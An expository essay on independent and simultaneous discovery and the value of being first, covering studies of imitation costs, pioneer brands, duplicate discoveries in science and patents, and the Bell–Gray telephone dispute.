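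The historian of technology Edward Constant examined steam turbines and Pelton water wheels in a 1978 article. In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval let steam expand in one step and drive a single wheel at very high speed. In the same decade Charles Parsons divided the expansion among many sets of blades, so that the turbine could turn more slowly. Simonton says steam turbine designs differ so much that calling them a multiple is meaningless. That seems too strong, since both machines turned steam into rotation without a piston. But the two inventors solved the problem of excessive speed differently, and someone looking for the last missing component would have found a different one in each machine.

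Simonton accepts the Pelton wheel as a genuine multiple. Lester Pelton and F. G. Hesse both invented it, though they started from rather different ideas. So the objection rules out only some multiples, and one has to look at the drawings to know which.

In science, the disagreement is more often about what question the discoverers were answering. Textbooks credit the conservation of energy to several people in the 1840s, but the historian Yehuda Elkana argued that they were working on different problems and did not all arrive at the same principle. Julius Robert Mayer started from physiology, after noticing how bright sailors' blood looked in the tropics, while James Joule had been studying the efficiency of electric motors.

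Mendel's laws, Kroeber's favourite case, raise the same difficulty. In *The Reification of Mendel*, Brannigan argues that Mendel's paper was about whether crossing varieties could produce new species, and that biologists around 1900 reinterpreted his experiments to suit their own debate about variation and natural selection. If so, the 35-year gap separates two uses of the pea experiments, and it's misleading to say that Mendel had modern genetics and everybody else ignored it. But the numerical patterns in the peas were the same in 1865 and 1900, so those patterns, at least, were discovered twice.

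The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in 1983, under which two people have made the same discovery only if it was the central message of both their works. He used it to deny that Michał Kalecki and a group of Stockholm economists had independently discovered the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, although they had published ideas that resembled parts of it. The test may be too strict for awarding credit, but it is sensible for judging foresight, because someone who mentions the crucial idea only in passing has probably not recognised its importance.

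Keeping only the closest matches may produce a shorter list on which a larger proportion of the cases were never independent, because close agreement in detail is a reason to suspect that one inventor had heard of the other's work. The closest match that Simonton describes is the achromatic lens, which combines two lenses of different materials so that each cancels the other's colour distortion. Chester Moore Hall made one around 1728 and kept it secret, and John Dollond patented almost exactly the same device in 1758. But Dollond had heard about Hall's lens indirectly, and had at least learned that such a lens was possible.

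### What defenders of inevitability can accept

Defenders of inevitability can accept the Poisson distribution and keep most of their view, because the mean depends on how many people are looking. If 2,000 people reach blindly into Price's orchard, they miss about 135 of the 1,000 apples. With 3,000 people they miss about 50, and with 5,000 about seven. This fits Merton's condition for inevitability, that enough people work on the problem. He thought one could, in principle, calculate how much duplication a problem needs before additional effort stops improving the odds.

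So chance and inevitability are less opposed as explanations than Simonton suggests. They differ mostly on how many people are working on the same problem, which surely varies from one problem to another. A list of multiples that includes both astronomy and sewing machines can give only an average across problems, but a forecaster needs to know about a particular one.

Defenders can also say that a loose match is good enough for many forecasts. Someone in 1880 who predicted that steam would soon drive generators without pistons would have been right whichever turbine succeeded. But the foresight argument is about the problem facing an engineer, who had to decide what to build and needed to know more than that. The hard part was choosing between a turbine with one wheel and one with many.

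Differences between designs matter much less to the no-lead argument. A generating company wants electricity and has little reason to care which principle a turbine works on. A rival with a different design can still take the first inventor's customers, and may find it easier to avoid infringing the patent.

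## Two views of what being first is worth

A rival may need years to take the first inventor's customers, and the inventor can earn or build a great deal in that time. Many economists and management scholars think leads usually erode, because copying costs less than inventing, knowledge leaks and staff change employers. Others think a lead can compound, because a firm that is ahead can use the time to gain things that are harder to copy than the invention. The two sides disagree partly because they use the word "lead" for different things.

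### Four kinds of lead

*Priority*, the credit for being first, is one of four kinds of lead. A *technical lead* is working technology, or the knowledge to build it, that rivals don't yet have. A *market lead* means selling more or making more profit than rivals. A *military lead* is the ability to defeat or coerce a rival with weapons that the rival can't match or counter.

A company can have one of these without the others. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sections of the body. As Teece recounts in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, EMI launched the scanner in the United States in 1973 and had lost the market lead by 1978. In October 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for inventing it. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue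 by another company. By contrast, IBM's personal computer of 1981 had neither an advanced design nor advanced parts for its time, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984.

Timing matters more for a military lead, because a country may lose a war before it can catch up. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and used two in a war within a month. The Soviet Union first tested one in 1949. A four-year head start would be unremarkable for a new product. Research on firms is about technical and market leads, so it is only indirect evidence about military ones.

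### Why leads erode

The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a 1981 study of the cost of imitating new products. The study covered 48 products that major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States had recently introduced. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much an imitation would cost and how long it would take. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. The costs covered everything from research to building the plant and starting to sell, including inventing around any patent.

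Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent of what the innovation had cost or more than 90 percent. For about one product in seven, imitating was at least as expensive as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from making related products, which no patent disclosed and rivals couldn't easily get. So the no-lead argument's claim that a close rival will soon have whatever the inventor has is reasonable on average but fails for a noticeable minority of products.

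Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent overall and about 30 percent for prescription drugs. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

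Mansfield (1985) used data from 100 American firms to study how quickly information gets out. Within 12 to 18 months of a firm's decision to develop something, rivals generally knew about it, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. The channels include employees who change jobs, publications, conversations with customers, plant tours and taking the product apart.

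Suppose a product takes five years to develop. A rival hears about the project after 18 months, starts at once and needs 70 percent as long, or three and a half years. Both firms finish on the same day. The rival would probably need longer, because it can't take apart a product that doesn't exist yet. But the example shows how a leak could produce what looks like simultaneous invention, even if the rival would never have started without the leak.

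Firms also need time to use what they learn. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used citations to measure this delay. The most common lag before one firm cited another's science was 3.3 years, and for technology it was 4.8 years. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's because a firm may know about a finding for years before building on it.

The best evidence that leads have become shorter is Agarwal and Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (2001). For 46 major product innovations, they measured the time from the first commercial sale to when competitors began to enter. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. A US patent lasted 17 years for most of the period studied, so a single patent per product can't explain the early average.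 Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and partly to growing markets.

With only forty-six products over a century, each period has just a few, so the exact averages may not be reliable, but a tenfold fall is hard to dismiss. A competitor that arrives after three years can still remain a distant second for decades, and the study measures only when competitors arrive.

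### What happens to pioneers

Finding out who ends up ahead requires following the pioneers, including those that went out of business. Many early studies didn't do this and relied instead on PIMS, a database in which businesses reported on themselves. In it, 52 percent of firms called themselves pioneers, including some that competed in the same product category.

This is a case of *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to get into the data. If the first firm to sell a product fails, nobody is left to fill in the questionnaire, and a successful later firm may believe it was first.

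Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used books and magazines, preferably from when each market was emerging. They examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories, although their main figures cover only 36 of these categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. They defined a category's pioneer as the first firm to sell in it, and counted a pioneer as having failed if sales under its original brand name had ended. They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when the market began to grow.

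| | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | First firms to sell | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | not in the data | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Currently the market leader | almost half | 11% | 53% |

About half of the gap between 29 and 10 percent comes from counting the pioneers that failed. The 19 that survived had an average market share of 19 percent, and including the 17 that failed as zeros lowers the average to 10 percent. Golder and Tellis suspect that much of the rest comes from early leaders that called themselves pioneers, which would fit the similar market shares in the table. On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the first firm, or five years after it in categories that began after the Second World War.

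The table doesn't show that waiting is safer than going first. Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders because those firms had already won the largest share of a growing market, so a low failure rate afterward is to be expected. The table leaves out the firms that waited, entered and failed. A fair comparison would follow every firm that entered second or third, and would probably show a failure rate well above 8 percent.

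The results also depend on how broadly one defines a market, as counts of multiples do. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines because 3M was selling a copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis have a good reply: if we divide markets finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something.

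In *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (1997), VanderWerf and Mahon tested whether researchers' methods had affected their findings. Tests that used market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. But VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out failed firms had made a difference. This may not contradict Golder and Tellis, because leaving out failures makes both pioneers and followers look better than they were. It distorts a comparison only if one group fails more often.

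Market share is also a poor guide to whether going first paid. A pioneer that sold its business for a good price after five years would count as a failure if the buyer dropped the name. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a 2003 study by Boulding and Christen, which found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, a long time to many investors, and less profitable after that. The data came from PIMS, so the pioneers that failed early are missing from this result too.

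### How a lead can compound

On the other side, Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) gave the standard list of ways a pioneer can benefit from being first. A pioneer may keep a technical lead, take control of scarce assets, or gain customers who would find it costly to switch. Ten years later, they added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

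A technical lead can grow because firms usually make a product more cheaply as they gain experience. If unit costs fall by 20 percent each time a firm doubles the total number it has made, a firm that has made four times as many as its rival has unit costs 36 percent lower. It can cut its price, sell more and learn faster still. But this works only if the learning stays inside the firm. Lieberman studied 39 chemical industries with strong learning effects and found that followers could still enter late, because knowledge of the production process had spread.

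The profits from being first can also help a firm stay ahead. Samsung spent heavily to catch up in memory chips, and later became the first to sell each new generation. It had little competition at the start of a generation, so it earned high profits, which it reinvested to be first with the next one.

The scarce assets might be raw materials, good locations or a place in customers' minds. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) says that seizing such assets seldom gives a large advantage in practice. Competition to get there first can also use up the gains. *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) examines petrol stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets. Its results fit a model in which firms fear that a rival will get in first, so they enter too early and lose much of the benefit of being first.

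Switching costs include retraining staff, replacing software and learning a new product. Network effects also discourage customers from switching, since someone who leaves a popular system loses contact with its other users. But network effects don't reliably protect the pioneer. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables that Lieberman and Montgomery report, pioneers generally survived for less time where network effects were strong, although the effect was more favourable for radical and technologically intensive products. A likely reason is that customers wait to see which system will win, and the pioneer may run out of money before they decide.

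Money market funds are good evidence that being first can matter even when copying is easy. The first fund of a new type had an average market share of 29 percent, the second 19 percent and the third 6 percent. Nobody needed a secret process or a factory to start one of these funds, so a technical lead can't explain much of the difference.

In their 1988 paper, Lieberman and Montgomery also listed four advantages for followers, and they never argued that pioneers usually win. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, and they can wait until it is clear what works and what customers want. A change in technology may give them a new way in, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. In later reviews, Lieberman and Montgomery put more weight on the possibility that skilled firms are both more likely to go first and more likely to succeed. If so, some of the apparent advantage of going first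 is due to skill.

Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though being first helps in some circumstances (*How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, UCLA Anderson Review, 2026). Large companies should probably aim to follow quickly, while a small start-up may have no good option except to go first. Lieberman also thinks luck plays a larger part than researchers like to admit.

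### When the inventor profits and when the follower does

Teece's theory explains how a firm can lose the market even if its invention works. An invention rarely earns money unless someone manufactures, distributes and services it, and Teece calls the resources needed to do this *complementary assets*. Some are generic, like the equipment in a running-shoe factory, which can make many different shoes. Others are specialised, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine.

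If an invention is hard to copy, because of a strong patent or a well-kept secret, the inventor will usually profit. An inventor who lacks generic assets can license the invention to a firm that has them. If the assets are specialised, protection gives the inventor time to build or buy them. It also allows time to correct a bad first design.

If the invention is easy to copy, the result depends on whether the market has settled on a *dominant design*, such as the Model T Ford among early cars. Before then, a follower can copy the basic idea, improve it and produce the version that becomes standard. The British manufacturer de Havilland introduced the Comet jet airliner before Boeing introduced the 707, but the Comet's design had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had invested too much money in it to switch to a design like Boeing's.

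Once the market has settled on a design, firms compete mainly on price, and whoever controls the specialised assets has the advantage. Teece explains EMI's failure this way. The scanner was more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and a smaller company, Technicare, already had experience selling and supporting medical equipment. Once the scanner was on sale, they could take it apart and copy its main features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, only three years after EMI's American launch.

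Teece's cases are illustrations, and it is easier to see which asset was crucial once the winner is known. Even EMI was slow to realise how much servicing would matter. Failed pioneers can disappear from case histories as easily as from databases. Teece says that Royal Crown was the first to sell diet cola and that Coca-Cola and Pepsi quickly took away its advantage. But Golder and Tellis found that a brand called Kirsch's No-Cal had been on sale since 1952, so Royal Crown was probably a follower too.

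Even so, the theory exposes a weakness in the no-lead argument, which rests on the assumption that an advantage is gone once rivals have the same technology. A firm with the only good distribution network can keep its market lead for years after losing its technical lead. The time between the first invention and the second may not matter much either. If two inventors finish on the same day and only one has a factory and a sales force, that one will probably do better.

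### Judging a particular case

It helps to check first whether a patent would stop a rival. Bell's telephone patents supported a monopoly, but patents typically added only about 7 percent to the cost of imitation in the electronics and machinery firms Mansfield studied. If a competent engineer could get the same result in a way the patent doesn't cover, the patent may delay competitors only a little.

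How well secrecy works depends on what rivals can learn from the product. Teece gives the example of petrochemical catalysts, materials that speed up chemical reactions. A rival who analyses one still can't work out how to make it, because its most important properties come from its physical structure. By contrast, anyone who reads a description of a mathematical method can use it. Secrecy also fails if key staff leave, or if the owner shares the knowledge, as Bell Labs did when it licensed the transistor.

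Assessing complementary assets means listing what customers will need besides the invention and finding out who already has it. A lead is most fragile when the invention is easy to copy and an established company owns the factories, sales network or service staff. It is safer when the inventor owns these assets, or when they are so common that no supplier can demand much of the profit.

Rapid improvement in a technology can help either the leader or later entrants. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a 2002 study of 36 product categories by Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. A 2016 study by Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas found that European mobile-phone companies that had been first with second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the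 third generation arrived. The Wright brothers also lost their lead while aeroplanes were improving quickly. But Samsung kept its lead in memory chips, which were also improving quickly.

The value of being first probably depends on whether a newcomer needs experience with the old generation to build the new one. Samsung's skills carried over from one memory chip to the next, so a rival that skipped a generation had more to learn. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered minicomputers very successfully, but firms could build personal computers without having made a minicomputer, and its lead was worth little once customers switched to them.

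## How often independent discovery happens when every idea is counted

How much a leader needs a patent, a factory or a head start in experience depends on how often a rival is close behind. Lists of famous multiples don't show how often that happens, because they don't include the total number of discoveries. The 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas collected could be about half of 300 discoveries or one in a thousand of 148,000.

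Several researchers have since taken every idea in a group, such as all projects in a field or all patent applications in a period, and counted how many had a duplicate. Every such count needs a rule for when two ideas are the same, and most leave out rivals who gave up.

### Counting in science

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American scientists whether anyone had ever beaten them to publishing a discovery. More than 60 percent said yes, according to *Competition in Science* (1974), and about a third worried that it might happen to their current work. Clancy points out that 1.2 percent of the 1,947 respondents said someone had already beaten them on their current project. If scientists are on average halfway through a project, and the risk is the same in both halves, others beat them to publication on about 2.5 percent of projects.

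The high figure and the low one are compatible. At 2.5 percent per project, a scientist who takes on 40 projects has about a 64 percent chance of losing at least one. So most scientists can lose a project at some point even though very few projects are lost.

Hagstrom's question counts only the researchers who were beaten to a result. If each of them lost to one rival, about 5 percent of projects had a duplicate. Respondents judged for themselves whether a rival's result was the same as theirs, which may inflate the figure. But anyone who never came across the rival's paper would have answered no, which would lower it.

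*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses records rather than anyone's memory. The records come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to upload a finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps it confidential until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams both upload structures of the same protein before either becomes public, neither can have copied it from the other's publication.

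In one such race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on March 27, 2013. A team in Leiden uploaded an almost identical one a week later. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. Clancy, using an earlier draft of their paper, reports that 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

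Both figures are probably too low. The count leaves out teams that lost before uploading anything, and Hill and Stein also dropped near-ties, where the two structures came out less than two weeks apart. The 67,297 projects include later structures of proteins already solved, which makes races look rarer still. A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), includes only the first structure of each protein, and about 7 percent of those were in a race. The one clear source of overcounting is that Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50 percent similar, so some pairs were not quite duplicates.

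Other fields may well have fewer duplicates than structural biology. Structural biologists mostly work on proteins that everyone already knows about, they solve nine out of ten with the same technique, and each protein has more or less one correct structure.

They also overestimate the danger. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average put their chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27 percent. The actual chance was about 3 percent. In this field, at least, the anxiety that Merton took as evidence of close rivals is a poor guide to how many rivals there are.

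Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, counted new words in 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health. They took a technical word as a sign that the field had absorbed an idea from elsewhere if it was new to these papers and then appeared in every later year. Between 2007 and 2011, five such words ("metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome") first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Of the 22 papers that introduced them, Painter and colleagues counted 19 as independent innovations.

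Clancy reports that 3,488 new terms were reused by at least one later paper, and that two or more papers introduced 197 of these, or 5.6 percent, in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is a more plausible rate of independent discovery, because some authors would have used the same new word in two of their own papers.

Even that figure may be too high, because papers can introduce the same word without making the same discovery. One of the papers that introduced "triglyceride" was about lung development in rats, and another was about metabolic disease in Samoans. The method would also miss two papers that expressed the same idea in different words, so this is probably the least reliable of these counts.

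Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, used citations to look for simultaneous discoveries. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to share the credit by citing both papers side by side. An algorithm found 10,927 pairs that are habitually cited this way, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. Many look like real duplicates, because the two papers tend to have similar wording and to come out at about the same time, often back to back in the same journal.

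Turning these pairs into a rate is much harder. The medical database that Bikard searched holds 29.3 million papers, which gives about four pairs for every 10,000 papers. But the algorithm can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite both. There are about 0.4 pairs per 100 eligible papers if one paper in ten meets these conditions, and nearly four if only one in a hundred does. Clancy doesn't know the actual share. An earlier version of the method, in Bikard's *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013), found only 578 pairs. Both versions also miss rivals who abandoned their work or whose papers nobody cited.

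### Counting in patents

Patent records give a much lower rate. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 patent interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with 6.3 million applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of 0.02 percent.

This is certainly an undercount. To keep out copycats, the Patent Office generally required two pending applications to be no more than three months apart, so the figure misses most rivals who applied later than that. It also misses anyone who heard about the other inventor and never applied. There is slight overcounting too, because the Patent Office decided in 3.5 percent of the cases that the two inventions were not the same.

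The cases also show how hard it is to establish independence. One was about a way of attaching the side struts that hold an artificial lens in place inside the eye. The rivals were a team at Allergan, a drug company in Irvine, California, and Larry Blake, who owned a small company in the same city and got the patent. Blake had consulted for Allergan on a different project until four months before he made the invention, but there were "no secrets" in the research department, according to testimony from Allergan's side.

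These rivals were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs of inventors working on the same technology. Ganguli and colleagues take this as evidence that some useful knowledge travels mainly between people who live near each other. If they are right, some of these rivals converged because of local knowledge that the rest of the field might not have had. That would weaken the foresight argument, which requires that the field as a whole could see the solution. Painter and colleagues found no such clustering, but they examined only 22 papers.

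A patent interference requires two parties to claim the same invention at nearly the same time. Cotropia and Schwartz, in a 2018 study that Clancy describes, looked for duplication over a longer period. They checked which of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 examiners later cited when rejecting someone else's application as not new. Over ten years, examiners cited about 14 percent of the patents this way.

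Many of those rejections affected only part of an application, since applicants often claim too much at first and later narrow their claims. Clancy adjusts for this using another study, in which 56 percent of applications received a novelty rejection at some point but only 32 percent failed altogether. So at most 32/56, or 57 percent, of novelty rejections ended the application. This adjustment reduces the 14 percent to about 8 percent in a decade, or 0.8 percent a year.

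Clancy rightly puts little weight on this number. Some of the later applicants had probably read the patent and were trying to get a variation of it past the examiner, which would make the figure too high. But inventors who search the records and find their idea already there often don't apply, so it could also be too low. Inventors do seem to avoid known ideas. The Patent Office used to publish applications only when it granted them, but then began to publish most of them after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, found that this earlier publication reduced the overlap between inventors' technologies. Another study, which Clancy cites, found 5 to 15 percent fewer applications that conflicted with pending ones.

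### From duplication to rediscovery

Kroeber and Merton wanted to know instead whether someone else would eventually have made a discovery if the first person hadn't. Clancy estimates the chance of this from duplication rates. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is a constant p each year, the chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰.

| Chance per year that someone else finds the idea | Chance that nobody has found it after 20 years |
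|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.8% | 85% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

Clancy uses a rate of 2 to 3 percent for a typical scientific paper. At that rate, if the person who had the idea dropped it, probably nobody else would publish it for at least two decades. The 10 percent figure is an illustration of what the rate might be for an important paper.

The calculation assumes a constant *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that someone still searching succeeds. The rate could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they lose interest. It can also change suddenly. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes how researchers gained access in July 2021 to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by an AI system called AlphaFold. Until then, determining each structure had taken a team months or years of experiments.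 An estimate based on the old rate would have greatly overstated how long the remaining proteins would take.

Clancy also treats the 2 to 3 percent as the risk over at least a year, which seems too long for the protein data. Hill and Stein's 3 percent covers only the period between submission and publication. If that period is four months, the risk is nearly 9 percent a year, and the chance that nobody else solves the protein within 20 years falls to about 16 percent. So redundancy is probably much higher for protein structures than Clancy's figures suggest.

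Another problem, which Clancy acknowledges, is that the formula gives every idea the same chance of being found. Suppose a fifth of ideas have a 10 percent chance per year and the rest have 1 percent. The average is 2.8 percent, so the formula would leave 57 percent of ideas unfound after 20 years. The correct figure is 68 percent, because other people soon find most of the popular ideas but hardly any of the unpopular ones. We can therefore infer little about a particular idea from an average rate unless we know which group the idea belongs to.

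### Ideas that look important in advance

Duplicated work tends to be more important than other work. In the protein data, papers from races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patents that blocked later applications were more valuable, judging by how often later patents cited them and whether their owners paid to renew them.

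But these all measure how important the work turned out to be. Forecasters, and anyone trying to explain why several teams chose the work, need to know whether it looked important beforehand.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's importance from facts that a scientist could have known before starting. They used a statistical model with more than 4,000 variables, including the type of protein, the organism it comes from, the gene that codes for it and how many papers had already discussed it, to predict how highly the eventual paper would rank in citations. The structures with the highest predicted rank were in races more than 10 percent of the time, and those with the lowest were in races less than 6 percent of the time. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were in races 3.8 percentage points more often than those at the 10th, an increase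 of more than 60 percent.

That is a moderate difference, but the measure is crude. The model explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, and scientists presumably know things about a protein that it leaves out, so the real connection between visible importance and rivalry is probably stronger. Clancy reports, again from an earlier draft, that the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

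How the teams worked also suggests that they expected rivals for the important proteins. They finished those structures more than two months sooner than the others, but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which makes it unlikely that important proteins were simply harder to solve. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied how important a hypothetical project seemed, and researchers from several fields expected more competition for the projects that seemed important.

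During the pandemic, for example, INSEAD Knowledge counted more than 150 teams looking for a Covid-19 vaccine. A problem whose importance was harder to see would probably attract fewer teams.

### Two long separations

Another way to test for redundancy is to separate two groups of scientists and see whether they make the same discoveries. War and politics have separated scientists this way at least twice, and Clancy describes a study of each case.

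The First World War largely cut off scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. They also compared paper titles. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from the Central Powers as to those from the United States. During the war, the matches from the Central Powers became less similar every year. The gap stopped growing after the war, when the journals began to arrive again, but it didn't close.

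So the two sides moved towards different problems. A strong version of the inevitability view would have predicted that they'd keep working on the same ones in parallel. But a title shows a paper's topic and not its findings, the war gave each side its own practical problems, and a few years is a short time in which to look for rediscovery.

The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Andrey Kolmogorov developed important results in probability from the 1930s onwards and trained a school of younger mathematicians in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold. Americans did much less in these areas than the size of their mathematical community would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, it turned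 out Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet papers much more. But the number of papers Americans published changed little, as did the number of citations those papers received, which would be surprising if Americans had just gained access to decades of major results they lacked. The most important Soviet results may have reached them earlier, or Americans may have already found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and checking how many had an American counterpart. Until someone does this, the Cold War evidence for lasting gaps rests heavily on anecdotes.

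The six wartime teams that independently derived the same nuclear formula all knew the answer mattered and roughly what they had to calculate. American mathematicians had no comparable reason to pursue the particular lines of research that Kolmogorov's students did.

This difference best explains why the famous cases and the full counts seem to disagree. When people can see beforehand that an idea will matter, several teams are likely to pursue it, and losing one team probably delays it only a little. There is much less reason to expect a second discoverer for an idea that is, as Clancy puts it, "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Nobody has directly measured how often such ideas are duplicated, because the ones that everyone missed are not in any database. But before anyone recognises their importance, they look like ordinary ideas, which seem to have few duplicates. Mendel's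 results, which nobody else discovered for 35 years, may be an example.

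## The telephone and the electric lamp: did rivals invent the same thing?

The telephone and the electric lamp are probably the most quoted examples of simultaneous invention. They can be studied more closely than the thousands of patents in a count of duplicates, because the inventors and their backers spent years in court arguing over who had invented what, which left detailed records of the rival devices. The lawsuits also settled who could sell the devices, which affected how long each leader stayed ahead.

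### What Bell and Gray described

Bell called his application of February 14, 1876 an "Improvement in Telegraphy", and most of it is about telegraphs. He and Gray had both been trying to build a multiplex telegraph, which would carry several messages on one wire by giving each its own musical tone. Bell's main idea was to use what he called an undulatory current, which gradually grows stronger and weaker instead of switching on and off. He listed five advantages of this current, none of them about speech.

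Speech appears towards the end of Bell's patent. One drawing shows the *magneto* method, in which a cone directs sound onto a stretched membrane and the membrane moves a piece of steel next to an electromagnet. The movement makes the current in the circuit rise and fall with the sound, and a similar instrument at the other end turns the current back into sound. Bell's fifth claim (a claim formally defines what a patent covers) was for transmitting "vocal or other sounds" with a current that varies in this way.

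Gray's document was a *caveat*, a notice to the Patent Office that he was working on an invention and wanted to know if anyone else applied for it. He wrote explicitly about conversations. His transmitter used *variable resistance*. The speaker's voice shakes a diaphragm, which moves a needle in a bath of liquid that forms part of the circuit. As the needle gets closer to an electrode at the bottom, the current has less liquid to cross, so the resistance falls and the current rises. Since current equals voltage divided by resistance, a swing between 9 and 11 ohms with a ten-volt battery makes the current vary between about 1.11 and 0.91 amps. At the far end, an electromagnet pulls on a second diaphragm with a force that follows the current, which reproduces the voice for the listener.

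Bell also described variable resistance, but only in his fourth claim and a short passage about a wire vibrating in "mercury or some other liquid". He didn't draw a transmitter that worked this way or explain how to build one. According to Hounshell, Gray sketched his liquid transmitter on February 11, about two months after thinking of it, and Bell sketched his on March 9, two days after receiving the patent. Bell's needle had a wedge-shaped tip, so more of its surface touched the liquid as it dipped deeper. On March 10 he used a liquid transmitter to send his first intelligible sentence.

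Bell and Gray had the same principle, a continuous current that varies with the voice, but they preferred different devices, since Bell favoured the magneto method.

### Whether Bell copied Gray

The liquid transmitter is the main reason to suspect Bell of copying Gray. Bell's first success came with a device much like the one Gray had described less than a month earlier in a confidential document called a caveat. The Telecommunications History Group notes that the variable-resistance idea was in the margin of Bell's application, as though somebody had added it later. A draft that Bell gave to George Brown, who was to seek a British patent for him, didn't include the idea. In 1886 the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore that he had shown Bell the caveat and taken money from him. Bell denied this, and Wilber had earlier sworn the opposite. But in an 1877 letter to Gray, Bell had admitted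 knowing that the caveat had something to do with a wire vibrating in water.

In 1887, lawyers for rival telephone companies alleged before the U.S. Supreme Court that Bell's attorneys had an "underground railroad" to the examiner's room, which let them steal Gray's idea and add it to Bell's application within five days of filing it. The Court rejected this. Bell had sworn to the application on January 20, three weeks before Gray's sketch. Brown's copy was a rough draft that differed from the application in more than thirty other places, so it was probably an earlier version. Bell's letter to his backer, Gardiner Hubbard, on May 4, 1875, also showed that he was already thinking about variable resistance.

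The letter is by far the best of this evidence, because it predates the caveat by nine months. The date of the oath proves less, since the accusation was that someone had altered the document after Bell swore to it.

The two men also reached the idea by different routes. Bell taught deaf students and knew the physics of speech, including Hermann von Helmholtz's experiments with electrically driven tuning forks. Gray, an electrical manufacturer, started in 1874 after he found a nephew in the bathroom playing with a battery circuit that made the zinc bathtub hum when the boy rubbed it. By the summer of 1875, each had concluded that a wire could carry speech.

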